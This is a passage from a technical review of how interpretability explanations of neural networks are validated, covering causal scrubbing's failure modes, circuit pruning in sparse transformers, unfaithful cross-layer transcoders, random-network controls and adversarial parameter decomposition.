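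Members of the Redwood team acknowledged that they should have included the constant guess. They still considered the explanation meaningful, because scrubbing preserves the network's confidence, so its errors add heavily to the loss. They expected that simply rescaling the scrubbed network's outputs would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess. The accuracy column gives this some support, with 82% for the scrubbed network and 74% for the constant guess. But the "72% recovered" figure does not mean that 72% of the network's behavior is understood.

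The first two rows show a different weakness. The first hypothesis omits the check on the opening bracket but still recovers 88%, and Chan and colleagues note that nobody would have known from this score alone that it was incomplete. Scrubbing penalizes a wrong feature only lightly if it is strongly correlated with the right one, as praise was with exclamation marks in the film reviews.

### Errors that cancel

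Causal scrubbing compares a network's average loss with and without scrubbing, so it can miss changes that cancel out across inputs. Suppose the network's loss is 0.7 on every input, and scrubbing under a false hypothesis lowers it to 0.2 on half of the inputs and raises it to 1.2 on the other half. The average is still 0.7, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, even though the loss on each input has changed by 0.5.

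Researchers who tested causal scrubbing on small synthetic graphs in 2023 called this cancellation. In their simplest example, the input is two bits and the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network outputs the first bit, which is wrong half the time. The hypothesis is that only the second bit matters, so scrubbing keeps the second bit and draws the first at random. The output is then random and still wrong half the time, so the hypothesis passes even though it is completely false.

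This network was no better than chance, so there was arguably no performance to explain. The other example avoids this objection. A network adds up a list of digits followed by a final number that is either 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The hypothesis is that the network ignores the final number. Scrubbing replaces a final 1 with −1 in a quarter of cases, which happens to cancel the error. In another quarter it replaces −1 with 1, which increases the error to 4. In the remaining half, the number doesn't change and the error stays at 2. The average error is therefore 2 both before and after scrubbing, compared with 6 for randomly assigned answers.

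Cancellation can occur only if the network makes mistakes, because scrubbing can't improve a perfect network's performance on some inputs to offset the damage on others. The bracket classifier made almost no mistakes on its test strings, but language models make many when predicting the next word of ordinary text.

Chan and colleagues had already described related failures. In one, a component adds 10 to the network's score for the correct next word, a second component subtracts 3, and the rest of the network adds 3. A hypothesis that includes only the first component predicts the correct total of 10 but omits the other effects. They did not expect effects to cancel exactly very often, but thought it might happen if a researcher kept adding helpful components to a hypothesis until it accounted for the loss. An automated search for the highest score would do the same, so such cancellation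 is much more likely when the explanation has been optimized.

The search can also hide omissions by rewriting the network's graph. Causal scrubbing permits any rewriting that leaves the output unchanged on every input in the dataset. If the output contains random noise, the hypothesis can split the noise into two equal halves and label both irrelevant. If scrubbing then draws the halves from different inputs, they partly average out, and the variance of the noise falls by half. With a hundred equal pieces drawn separately, it would fall by 99%. The scrubbed network then performs better than the real one, so the hypothesis can leave out something useful without lowering the score.

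A hypothesis can even include information that the network cannot compute. In another example by Chan and colleagues, a network must guess one bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number. Half the questions are marked easy and half hard. On easy questions, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard questions, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. "I don't know" always scores 0. The network gets its best average score, 0.25 points, by guessing on easy questions and answering "I don't know" on hard ones.

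The false hypothesis is that the network gives its guess on easy questions and the correct answer on hard ones. Scrubbing replaces a hard question whose answer is 1 with any question for which the hypothesis predicts the output 1. Half of the replacements are hard questions, on which the network outputs "I don't know". The other half are easy questions on which the network guessed 1, and this 1 counts as a correct answer to the original hard question. The average on hard questions rises from 0 to 5 points, and the overall average from 0.25 to about 2.6. The averages rise because scrubbing uses the correct answers to select replacements, even though the network has learned nothing.

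A milder problem arose in the bracket experiment itself. Chan and colleagues broke down the third head's input by position, drew each position from a different string, and recovered 77% of the loss. They then made the hypothesis more specific by stating which terms of the sum at each position mattered, and drew the terms separately too. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and would normally score lower, but this one recovered 84%. Their explanation is that a position can carry a faint sign of imbalance even if the string passes the order check there. One such sign among up to 40 positions is enough for the head to classify the string as unbalanced, and mixing terms from four strings dilutes the signs. Chan and colleagues do not consider the improvement legitimate, because the hypothesis equally permits drawing the terms together, which gives 77% again. They were careful researchers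 testing a hypothesis they believed, and they noticed the problem, but a search procedure that maximized the score would have kept the 84% version.

### Hypotheses that claim too little

A hypothesis can also pass because it leaves open most of what a reader wants to know. Suppose part of a network compares two digits, x and y, by checking whether 1/x is less than 1/y, and the hypothesis describes this part as a single node that computes whether x is greater than y. For digits from 1 to 9, the two calculations always give the same answer, so the hypothesis passes with a scrubbed loss of 0. Computer scientists call such functions extensionally equivalent, meaning they give the same output for every input under consideration, however they compute it.

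The hypothesis is strictly correct, since it describes only what the part outputs. But a reader may mistake it for a description of the method and apply it to other inputs. For example, if x is 1 and y is −1, x is greater than y but 1/x is not less than 1/y.

When a hypothesis breaks the algorithm into several nodes, causal scrubbing can also test the method the network uses. Buck Shlegeris, one of the technique's creators, gives the example of a network that sorts lists. If the interpretation graph gives the steps of one sorting algorithm and the network uses a different one, the interpretation should fail the test. The experiments on synthetic graphs support this. One graph added four digits from left to right, and the researchers tested hypotheses with all 24 possible orders. Swapping the first two digits, which doesn't change the intermediate sums, left the scrubbed loss at about 0. Other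 orders raised the loss, and they raised it more when they got more of the intermediate sums wrong.

Hypotheses at the other extreme contain no specific claims. Under the hypothesis that every part of the network matters, and so does all the information in every part, no two different inputs are interchangeable, so causal scrubbing makes no swaps and returns the original loss, a perfect score. A lookup table also gets a perfect score. The rules permit any rewriting of the network that gives the same outputs on the dataset, so one can replace the whole network with a list of inputs and outputs and explain that list instead. If the network makes no errors on the dataset, the loss is always zero, and one can even replace the whole loss calculation with the constant 0.

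Some tests in this family can reject the claim that everything matters. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev, 2023) compares causal scrubbing with two alternatives and shows that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. One alternative, developed by Geiger and colleagues, makes matching changes in the network and the interpretation graph, including changes that should alter the output, and compares the results. Suppose an interpretation graph passes the whole input along unchanged until the last step. Replacing a middle node's value with one from another input should then give the other input's output. If the network doesn't behave this way, the hypothesis fails. Causal scrubbing never makes this change, because it only makes swaps that should have no effect under the hypothesis.

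A hypothesis can score higher on causal scrubbing by describing the network more accurately or by claiming less about it. Chan and colleagues did both in a second experiment, on a two-layer language model. They studied induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Mr. Dursley" appeared earlier in a text, for example, these heads help the model predict "ley" after "Mrs. Durs". Replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from other texts raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the researchers measured how much of this difference each hypothesis recovered. The textbook account of induction heads recovered only 35%. A more general hypothesis, which let information reach the heads by more routes, recovered 89%. It captured something real about the model, but part of its higher score came from forbidding swaps that the first hypothesis had permitted.

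Ideally, specific hypotheses would score higher. Chan and colleagues say they do not know how to achieve this, though they suggest a limit on how far a hypothesis may restrict the random choice of inputs.

### Proposed repairs

Comparing losses input by input, and averaging the sizes of the changes instead of the losses, prevents errors on different inputs from cancelling. In the example with losses of 0.2 and 1.2, this gives an average change of 0.5 instead of 0. Redwood researchers had reportedly begun looking at individual losses by 2023. But opposing errors can also cancel within a single input. If three components contribute +10, −3 and +3 on every input, a hypothesis that includes only the first still predicts every loss correctly.

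Other critics propose comparing the outputs of the scrubbed and original networks directly, for example with a divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Two networks can have the same loss and still give different outputs, so comparing only their losses can miss the disagreement. The two-bit example would fail a test that compares outputs directly.

Shlegeris objects that a divergence between outputs penalizes explanations for leaving out harmless noise. Networks often store several features in the same units, so the features interfere with each other. If the interference is effectively random, an explanation of why the network performs well can omit it, but the divergence would still count every random difference in output against the explanation. Chan and colleagues add that predicting every output correctly does not prove that an explanation's claims about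 the network's internals are correct.

The reply to Shlegeris's objection is that noise on one dataset may matter on another. A network might have a rule of thumb that neither helps nor hurts on average in the test data but becomes crucial on new inputs. A leftover memorized pattern could be harmless in testing and harmful afterwards. If removing something changes the outputs, the explanation has missed part of what the network does. This reply seems stronger when the explanation comes from an optimizer, because a false explanation can score well if its errors fall among the differences that the score ignores as noise. Shlegeris's objection is reasonable for a researcher who only wants to know why a network does well on one dataset.

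Shlegeris also came to regret presenting causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. He now prefers to describe it as a way to calculate a strong prediction that follows from a hypothesis, which is that making all the permitted swaps will leave the average unchanged. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis has a problem, but passing this one demanding experiment falls far short of guaranteeing that the hypothesis is sound.

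A hypothesis implies that every permitted set of swaps is harmless, so an examiner could look for the set that makes the hypothesis look worst instead of only sampling swaps at random. In the example with three numbers, node A might respond only weakly when the first number is exactly 3. Random swaps would rarely use that activation, but an adversary could swap it in every time. Looking for the worst result also prevents cancellation, because an improvement on one set of swaps cannot make up for damage on another.

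The worst case gives less information than the average about how wrong a hypothesis is. Using it could also make the test less complete, because a single odd input could cause the test to reject a hypothesis that is right about nearly everything.

Chan and colleagues propose that the adversary instead offer a second hypothesis. The checker joins the two, allowing only the swaps that both allow. If the joined hypothesis gives a noticeably different loss, the original left out something important. With the contributions of +10, −3 and +3, the adversary adds the component that subtracts 3, and the predicted score drops from 10 to 7, which exposes the omission.

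The two-bit example shows that the adversary has to choose its addition well. The false hypothesis was that only the second bit matters. Adding the whole first bit rules out all swaps and restores the original network, whose error rate is 0.5, the same as under the false hypothesis. A better choice is to add that the first bit matters only when the second bit is 1. The inputs 01 and 11 then keep their own outputs, which are both wrong, while 00 and 10 are still swapped at random and are wrong half the time. The error rate rises to 0.75, and the hypothesis fails.

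According to Chan and colleagues, joining handles all their counterexamples. But the adversary may need to rewrite the network's graph in a way that is incompatible with the original hypothesis, and nobody knows how to join the two hypotheses in that case. Forbidding rewrites would avoid this, but researchers need them to express many ordinary hypotheses. The Alignment Research Center, another AI safety organization, had worked on essentially the same problem without solving it.

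Chan and colleagues suspect that no efficient algorithm can reject every false explanation. They guess that the task is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient general method for it is known. On this view, accepting an explanation is always provisional, because a new objection may overturn it. The quality of the check then depends on the adversary, which might miss an objection that exists.

Redwood has also described experiments in learning causal scrubbing hypotheses by gradient descent, the usual method for training networks. It added two constraints intended to stop the learned hypotheses from exploiting the score. The first penalized the number of dimensions a hypothesis used in the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer of a transformer adds its results. This discouraged the claim that everything matters. The second required that the scrubbed network's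 predictions change little when an adversary restored parts the hypothesis treated as unimportant. Redwood did not claim that these constraints answered every objection to causal scrubbing. Later work has similarly trained decompositions of networks against adversarial ablations.

### Statistical guarantees for a moving search

Two papers from 2026 address the more ordinary problem of researchers looking at results during testing and changing their plans accordingly. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, observes that a typical evaluation runs a few thousand interventions and reports a single number. His method covers causal scrubbing and other tests that intervene on a network's activations. It treats the reported score as an estimate of an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, and puts bounds around the estimate.

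If the number of tests is fixed in advance and each score lies between 0 and 1, a standard formula shows that about 4,600 tests are enough to keep the error to at most 0.02 with 95% confidence. This guarantee no longer holds if the researcher checks repeatedly and stops when the result looks good. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often someone looks. The simplest version spreads the permitted 5% risk of error over all possible stopping points, and after 4,600 tests its margin is about 0.048 instead of 0.02. A more elaborate version, which exploits low variation in the scores, reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in his experiments. On a well-studied circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small and on networks that classify handwritten digits, the method certified some high scores, but some apparent differences between explanation methods lacked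 statistical support.

The method lets the tester find failures sooner by sampling more interventions that resemble earlier failures. It weights each result to correct for this uneven sampling, so the estimate still applies to the original distribution. However, the guarantee covers only the average. If a hypothesis fails completely on one kind of swap that makes up 0.5% of the distribution, and is perfect otherwise, its certified score can approach 99.5% however quickly the tester finds the failure.

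*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) sets stricter rules for claims about which internal variables a model uses when it explains its own decisions. Researchers may revise a measurement freely on development data, but must then freeze it and run it once on the test data. If it fails, they may not try another, on the grounds that a success after a series of discarded attempts is not evidence. By the n-times-s bound, that reason is too strong for three attempts at a check that rarely passes false claims, but close to the truth for a search through thousands of causal scrubbing hypotheses.

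The paper also requires controls that remove the variable in question but keep everything else as similar as possible. If a direction in activation space fitted to shuffled labels has the same effect as the one fitted to the real labels, the effect is no evidence for the claim. A similar control for causal scrubbing would be to randomly reassign the features in the interpretation graph and let the same search optimize the resulting nonsense hypothesis for just as long. If the nonsense hypothesis recovers 85% of the loss, then recovering 89% is only weak evidence for an explanation.

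## Circuits found by pruning a network until the task still works

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis that somebody has already written down, whereas pruning also produces the hypothesis. An optimizer deletes as much of a network as it can while the rest still performs some task, and researchers take whatever remains as the circuit for that task. The usual test of a circuit is whether it keeps working when everything else is ablated, which is what the optimizer already selected it to do.

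Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) had already used gradient descent to choose which weights and connections of a language model to keep, in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. Their objective rewards small circuits that reproduce the full model's answers and whose removal leaves the rest of the model doing no better than guessing. But in ordinary networks, circuits made of individual neurons and weights tend to be too large for a person to read. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training networks in which most weights are zero.

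### Sparse networks and learned deletions

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest networks. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. But sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ("dense") networks of similar ability.

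The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. In one, the network has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The procedure prunes nodes, which are single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, or single reads from or writes to the residual stream.

1. Give every node an adjustable number. A node with a positive number stays. A node with a negative number is deleted, which means that its activation is frozen at its average over the training data.
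2. Run the network on prompts for the task with these deletions in place, and compute the task loss plus a small penalty for every node kept.
3. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent to lower this total. Deleting a node is a sudden jump with no slope to follow, so the procedure substitutes the slope of a smooth curve.
4. At the end, find the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15. This corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

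Tuning the pruning settings took 256 runs for each combination of network and task. At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense network that predicted code equally well.

Some of the circuits are easy to follow. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the position where the string has to close.

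Gao and colleagues validated the circuits in several ways. Keeping only the circuit preserves performance, but pruning guarantees that. They also ablated only the circuit's nodes, and the network then did badly on the task. This second test is more informative because their objective did not reward passing it, whereas Yu and colleagues train for a similar result directly. But it shows only that the network's performance on the task depends on these nodes. The nodes could still do something in the full network that they do not do in the circuit.

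The best evidence for these circuits comes from predictions about the full network. The circuit for closing nested lists finds the nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If the network works this way, a long list should dilute the signal and make the network close a nested list as if it were flat. The unpruned network makes this mistake, and so do dense networks of similar ability. The pruning objective did not reward correct predictions about long lists.

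They did not claim that the circuits were completely faithful and acknowledged that the circuits fall short of causal scrubbing. It was much harder for a circuit to keep working when deleted activations were replaced with values from random inputs instead of averages. They considered the shortfall tolerable, partly because pushing activations away from their normal values should harm performance much more often than it helps.

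### Four tests of the pruned circuits

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on networks trained on short stories and confirmed much of it. The sparse networks had smaller circuits than the dense one on two pronoun tasks, as did two of the sparse networks on a task about question marks. The circuits he inspected looked interpretable.

In his version, Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average, because this usually gave much smaller circuits. Yu and colleagues defend zeros as the strictest choice, since an average or a value from another input can retain some information about the task. But a zero can still help a circuit, even though it carries no information, if the network's reaction to it happens to suit the task. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the circuit for a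 simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes.

Drori started with a nonsense task. In the ordinary pronoun task, the network completes sentences such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". He changed the right answers to "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with an accuracy above 95%. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but a 30-node circuit is still small, and a researcher who was shown one for an unfamiliar task would have no reason to find its size suspicious.

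The next test concerned attention. In the full network, one head attends strongly from the last word to the name, as expected of a head that fetches the name's gender. The pronoun circuit includes this head but none of the nodes that determine where it attends, so it attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because it keeps only channels that are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so averaging over the whole sentence still yields the name's gender. Anyone reading the circuit would conclude that the network doesn't need to locate the name, but locating it is a crucial part of what the full network does.

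Drori also compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning, and found that some had changed meaning. One node responds to female names in the circuit but to male names in the full network. Another helps choose the punctuation in the circuit by distinguishing questions from statements. In the full network, its activation at the end of a sentence does not indicate whether the sentence is a question, so it cannot help choose the punctuation in this way.

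The last test was whether a circuit predicts what the network does on new prompts. It used sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should match the first person ("him"). In all the prompts used for pruning, the two names had opposite genders. A circuit can therefore succeed on them either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. For example, after "when Leo was at the store, Peter urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

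The full network was right on 89% of the opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender prompts, so it must mostly match the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, changing only the random starting values of the mask and the order of the data. In 77 runs the circuit reached a loss below 0.15, but many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they used the wrong rule. Given the drop from 89% to 81%, that rule could play a minor part in the full network, but a circuit that contains only that rule predicts failure on same-gender prompts, which the network usually gets right.

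Testing on more opposite-gender prompts would not have exposed these circuits, for the same reason that testing on more reviews from the same website would not have exposed the exclamation-mark detector. A researcher who pruned only once would also have been unaware that another random start could produce a circuit with the opposite behavior.

### Amplification by the final normalization

Such small circuits succeed partly because of the normalization layer at the end of the network. This layer divides the residual stream by its overall size before the transformer turns the stream into word probabilities. Deleting most of the network makes the stream smaller, so the layer divides by a smaller number and magnifies whatever is left.

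Suppose that 20 nodes in the full network each push the stream by 0.5 towards the right answer, for a total of 10, and that the stream has size 50. Normalization divides the push by the stream's size, giving 10/50 = 0.2. If a circuit keeps only two of the 20 nodes and the stream's size falls to 5, the total push is 1 before normalization and 1/5 = 0.2 after it. The circuit appears to show that two nodes produce the whole effect, although they contribute only a tenth of it in the full network.

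To remove this advantage, Drori ran the full network on each batch of prompts, saved the numbers it divided by, and made the pruned network divide by the same numbers. In the example, the two nodes would then contribute only 1/50 = 0.02. As expected, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Whether the larger circuits were more faithful depended on the network. In the larger of two sparse networks, freezing the normalization made circuits generalize better to same-gender prompts. In the smaller one it made them generalize worse, which surprised him and for which he had no firm explanation. He had tuned the pruning settings once for each network and task and then used them for all 100 random starts, so the settings may by chance have suited one network and not the other. He still thinks freezing is right in principle.

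It would not remove every source of amplification in the original method. After pruning, Gao and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to the network's final outputs, because the pruned networks are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this is principled in general. A fitted scale can make up for a push that is too weak, much as the normalization does.

### How deleting parts can create a mechanism

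Pruning can create a mechanism that was not in the original network, even though it only removes parts. What a node computes depends on its inputs, so removing some of those inputs can change what it computes.

A hypothetical unit adds two signals. Signal A is +1 after a female name and −1 after a male name, and signal B is always the exact opposite. Their sum is 0 for every name, so in the full network the unit carries no information about gender. If pruning deletes signal B, the unit becomes a perfect gender detector. The resulting circuit does the task, and all its weights come from the full network, but the unit did not detect gender in that network.

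Choosing what to delete is therefore a form of training, even though no weights change. A network with 10,000 nodes contains more than 10^87 circuits of 30 nodes, and gradient descent searches them for ones that do the task. Drori points to earlier experiments in which masking alone made vision networks with random weights perform well.

This also weakens the defense of using averages as replacements. Gao and colleagues are probably right that unusual activations harm performance much more often than they help. That would be a sufficient defense if the deletions were random. But an optimizer selects the combinations of deletions that happen to help, and their rarity matters little if the search is good at finding them.

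A better test uses deletions that the optimizer did not choose. If the nodes outside the circuit are irrelevant, it shouldn't matter which are present, so a checker can restore random subsets and see whether the circuit still works. In the example, restoring signal B would turn off the supposed gender detector. Some researchers go further and let an adversary choose the subsets.

As another check, Drori ranked the nodes of the full network by how much the loss rose when he ablated each one, and counted how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit he looked at did poorly. But he could not interpret many of the missing nodes, and he suspects they only keep activations in their usual range, much like a constant. A circuit could reasonably leave those out, so he did not trust this measure either.

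Drori concludes only that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and says his results have little bearing on whether training with sparse weights is promising. They do affect how to read the headline comparison, because the circuits that are 16 times smaller were found by pruning. The ratio shows that a small working circuit is much easier to extract from a sparse network. Finding out whether the mechanisms the network actually uses are also smaller would require repeating the comparison with a pruning method that passes a good test of faithfulness. Drori suggests a test like causal scrubbing, though he fears it may be too strict.

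### Transcoders that skip a step

Researchers can also find circuits without pruning for the task loss by drawing attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to a particular output. Drori expects these graphs to be more faithful than pruned circuits because they are not pruned directly for task performance. But their features usually come from a replacement for part of the network, and that replacement is also optimized through training.

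The replacement consists of transcoders. A transcoder takes the same input as one of the network's MLP layers, which process each position separately, and predicts that layer's output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The same feature often reappears in successive layers, which clutters the graph, so Anthropic proposed cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input from one layer but can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

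*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes how this can go wrong in a network whose mechanism the researchers built by hand. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and must decide whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If a is +1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both e and f are 0. The second layer combines the intermediate results e, f, g and h in one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

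A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its eight working features were all in the first layer and together formed a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the answer is yes and wrote that answer directly to the output of the second layer. The intermediate results therefore play no part in the transcoder's final answer, whereas cutting the connection between the two layers of the real network destroys its answer. An ordinary transcoder for each layer, trained on the same data, did recover both steps.

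The longer write-up of the transcoder experiments traces the error to the training objective, which rewards accurate outputs and penalizes active features. Once a feature is active in the first layer, letting it write to later layers adds almost nothing to the penalty, while activating a new feature in a later layer adds more. Some versions of the penalty also account for how strongly a feature writes, but they combine its outputs to all layers into one vector and measure that vector's length. For equally strong outputs, the length grows with the square root of the number of layers, so writing to four layers incurs only twice the penalty of writing to one. An explanation that uses this shortcut therefore gets a lower penalty than a faithful one, and nothing else in the objective favors the faithful one.

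The evidence from real language models is weaker. In cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, which was not the case in per-layer transcoders. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, the two kinds of transcoder led to different explanations of how the model continues the text of the MIT software license with the word "sell". The cross-layer version suggested pure memorization. The per-layer version also contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Weakening these features made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a license the researchers had made up, which suggests that the features are real. However, the researchers concede that nobody knows the true mechanism and that the cross-layer explanation might be correct.

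Per-layer transcoders can also diverge from the mechanism they imitate. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows this with a network that computes absolute values using two neurons.

One proposed fix is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to, so that writing to four layers carries four times the penalty of writing to one. The researchers had not tested this, and a reader who tried something similar on the Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were spread over the layers. Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers. Training would then take less compute, but shortcuts within that range would still be possible.

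A commenter on the write-up asked whether the skipped step matters if the outputs are always right, and suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than +1 and −1 to see whether the transcoder fails. On this view, an unfaithful explanation is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The reply was that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every input and still be different methods. The difference matters to anyone who traces a circuit to find out whether a model calculates an answer or has memorized it.

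### Random networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem and worse. They list reports of almost every family of methods, including circuit discovery, producing plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

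They propose a statistical test. Apply the same method to the trained network and to B copies with randomized weights, and give each resulting explanation a score. Then calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy matches the trained network, the p-value rises to 0.095 and the explanation fails the test.

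The experiments applied this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on 20 random copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. The test can therefore reject some results that look impressive compared with guessing and still accept others.

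Nobody in these experiments ran the test on pruned circuits, but it would be easy to define. One would prune each random network as thoroughly as the trained one and compare how well circuits of the same size do the task. This would take a lot of computation. With 256 pruning runs per network and task, as in the work by Gao and colleagues, 20 random networks would need 5,120 runs per task.

A random-weights test would probably miss some of the failures that Drori found. Circuits with the wrong pronoun rule rely on what a trained network has learned about which names are male and female, so they could easily outperform anything pruned from random weights. His nonsense task is a useful complement because it keeps the trained network and changes the task, much as a nonsense hypothesis could serve as a control for causal scrubbing.

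Méloux and colleagues themselves say that beating a random network is a very low bar. They see identifiability as the deeper problem: whether the evidence singles out one explanation. If a network contains two pathways that can each do the task alone, a circuit with either pathway passes, and more precise measurements don't help choose between them. They want researchers to state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, which forms it may take and how to measure its errors. Researchers can then check whether one explanation does best, and report the uncertainty if several do equally well, as Drori's two pronoun rules do on opposite-gender prompts.

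## Decomposing a network so that it survives adversarial ablation

A pruned circuit can fail when some of the deleted parts are restored, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained for resistance to such changes in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits a network's weights into small pieces and estimates which few matter on each input. It trains both the pieces and the estimates against an optimizer that searches for harmful ways to remove the other pieces. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, led the project.

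VPD is the third method in a series. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed decomposing a network's parameters instead of its activations. They used attributions to approximate each component's influence on the output, and tested the idea on toy models. The method needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) therefore replaced attributions with random ablations, to which VPD adds adversarial ones.

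### Four properties

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, which turn one list of activations into another. VPD writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each the product of two vectors, U and V. A piece reduces the incoming activations to one number, their strength in the direction V, and outputs that number times U. A second network, trained together with the pieces, gives every piece a causal importance at every position in a text, ranging from 0 if the piece should be removable there to 1 if it should not.

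Training aims for four properties:

- Parameter-faithful: the pieces add up to the original weights. Any remainder counts as an extra piece whose importance is always 0.
- Minimal: as few pieces as possible are important on any one input.
- Mechanistically faithful: every set of pieces that includes all the important ones is enough to compute the output on that input.
- Simple: each piece contains as little computation as possible. Without this condition, the whole network could count as a single piece.

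The rank-one form only partly ensures simplicity, because a rank-one piece can still combine two unrelated mechanisms that the network uses on different texts. VPD therefore adds another penalty, which is slightly larger for one piece that is important half the time than for two pieces combined that are each important a quarter of the time.

### Why every combination has to be removable

Suppose a network's score for the next word "her" is 8, and a decomposition assigns importance 0 to two pieces that contribute +5 and −5 to that score. Removing both leaves the score at 8, so the decomposition passes a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once. But removing only the second piece raises the score to 13. Both pieces affect the output, but their effects cancel. Under VPD's definition, both are important on this input.

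The definition also covers partial removal, in which a piece keeps some fraction of its strength. If the two pieces keep fractions r₁ and r₂, the error in the score is 5(r₁ − r₂).

| Kind of removal | Fractions kept | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Random | each drawn evenly from 0 to 1 | 4.2 on average |
| Adversarial | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 25 |

Random removal exposes the error here but understates it. With thousands of pieces, it can understate the error much more, because random effects tend to average out and the worst combinations almost never come up. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversary, a later adversarial search could find removals that made the reconstruction worse than random.

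A more extreme false decomposition has a separate piece for every text in the dataset. Each piece reproduces the network's output on its own text and has importance 0 on all the others. Keeping only the important piece gives a perfect result on every text, although the pieces have nothing to do with how the network works. This decomposition is another version of the lookup table that passes causal scrubbing. VPD's requirement excludes it because the pieces for other texts would ruin the output if they were left in.

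The same requirement lets a researcher merge explanations. If one set of pieces accounts for the output on one text and another set accounts for the output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

There is some evidence that the requirement prevents this kind of memorization. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of features used grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

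### The adversarial reconstruction loss

Let g be a piece's importance on an input. The adversary chooses a number r between 0 and 1, and the piece is then multiplied by

m = g + (1 − g)r

If g is 1, m is 1 whatever the adversary chooses. If g is 0, m equals r, so the adversary can remove the piece fully, partly or not at all. If g is 0.6, m lies between 0.6 and 1.

Multiplying every piece by its m and adding them up gives the altered weights W′(r). For a batch of B texts, the adversarial reconstruction loss is

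L = max over r of (1/B) Σ D( f(x | W), f(x | W′(r)) )

The sum runs over the texts x in the batch. f(x | W) stands for the next-word probabilities that the network computes with weights W, and D is the KL divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Nobody can calculate this maximum exactly. In the decomposed language model, about 9,800 of the pieces in use are unimportant at a typical position, which allows more than 10^2,900 combinations even if each piece is either kept or removed entirely. VPD approximates the maximum by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts r in the direction that increases the divergence. Each training step makes three such adjustments, then changes the pieces and importances to reduce the divergence. A second loss, with r drawn at random, has equal weight. The other loss terms penalize important pieces, frequently important pieces and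 the remainder.

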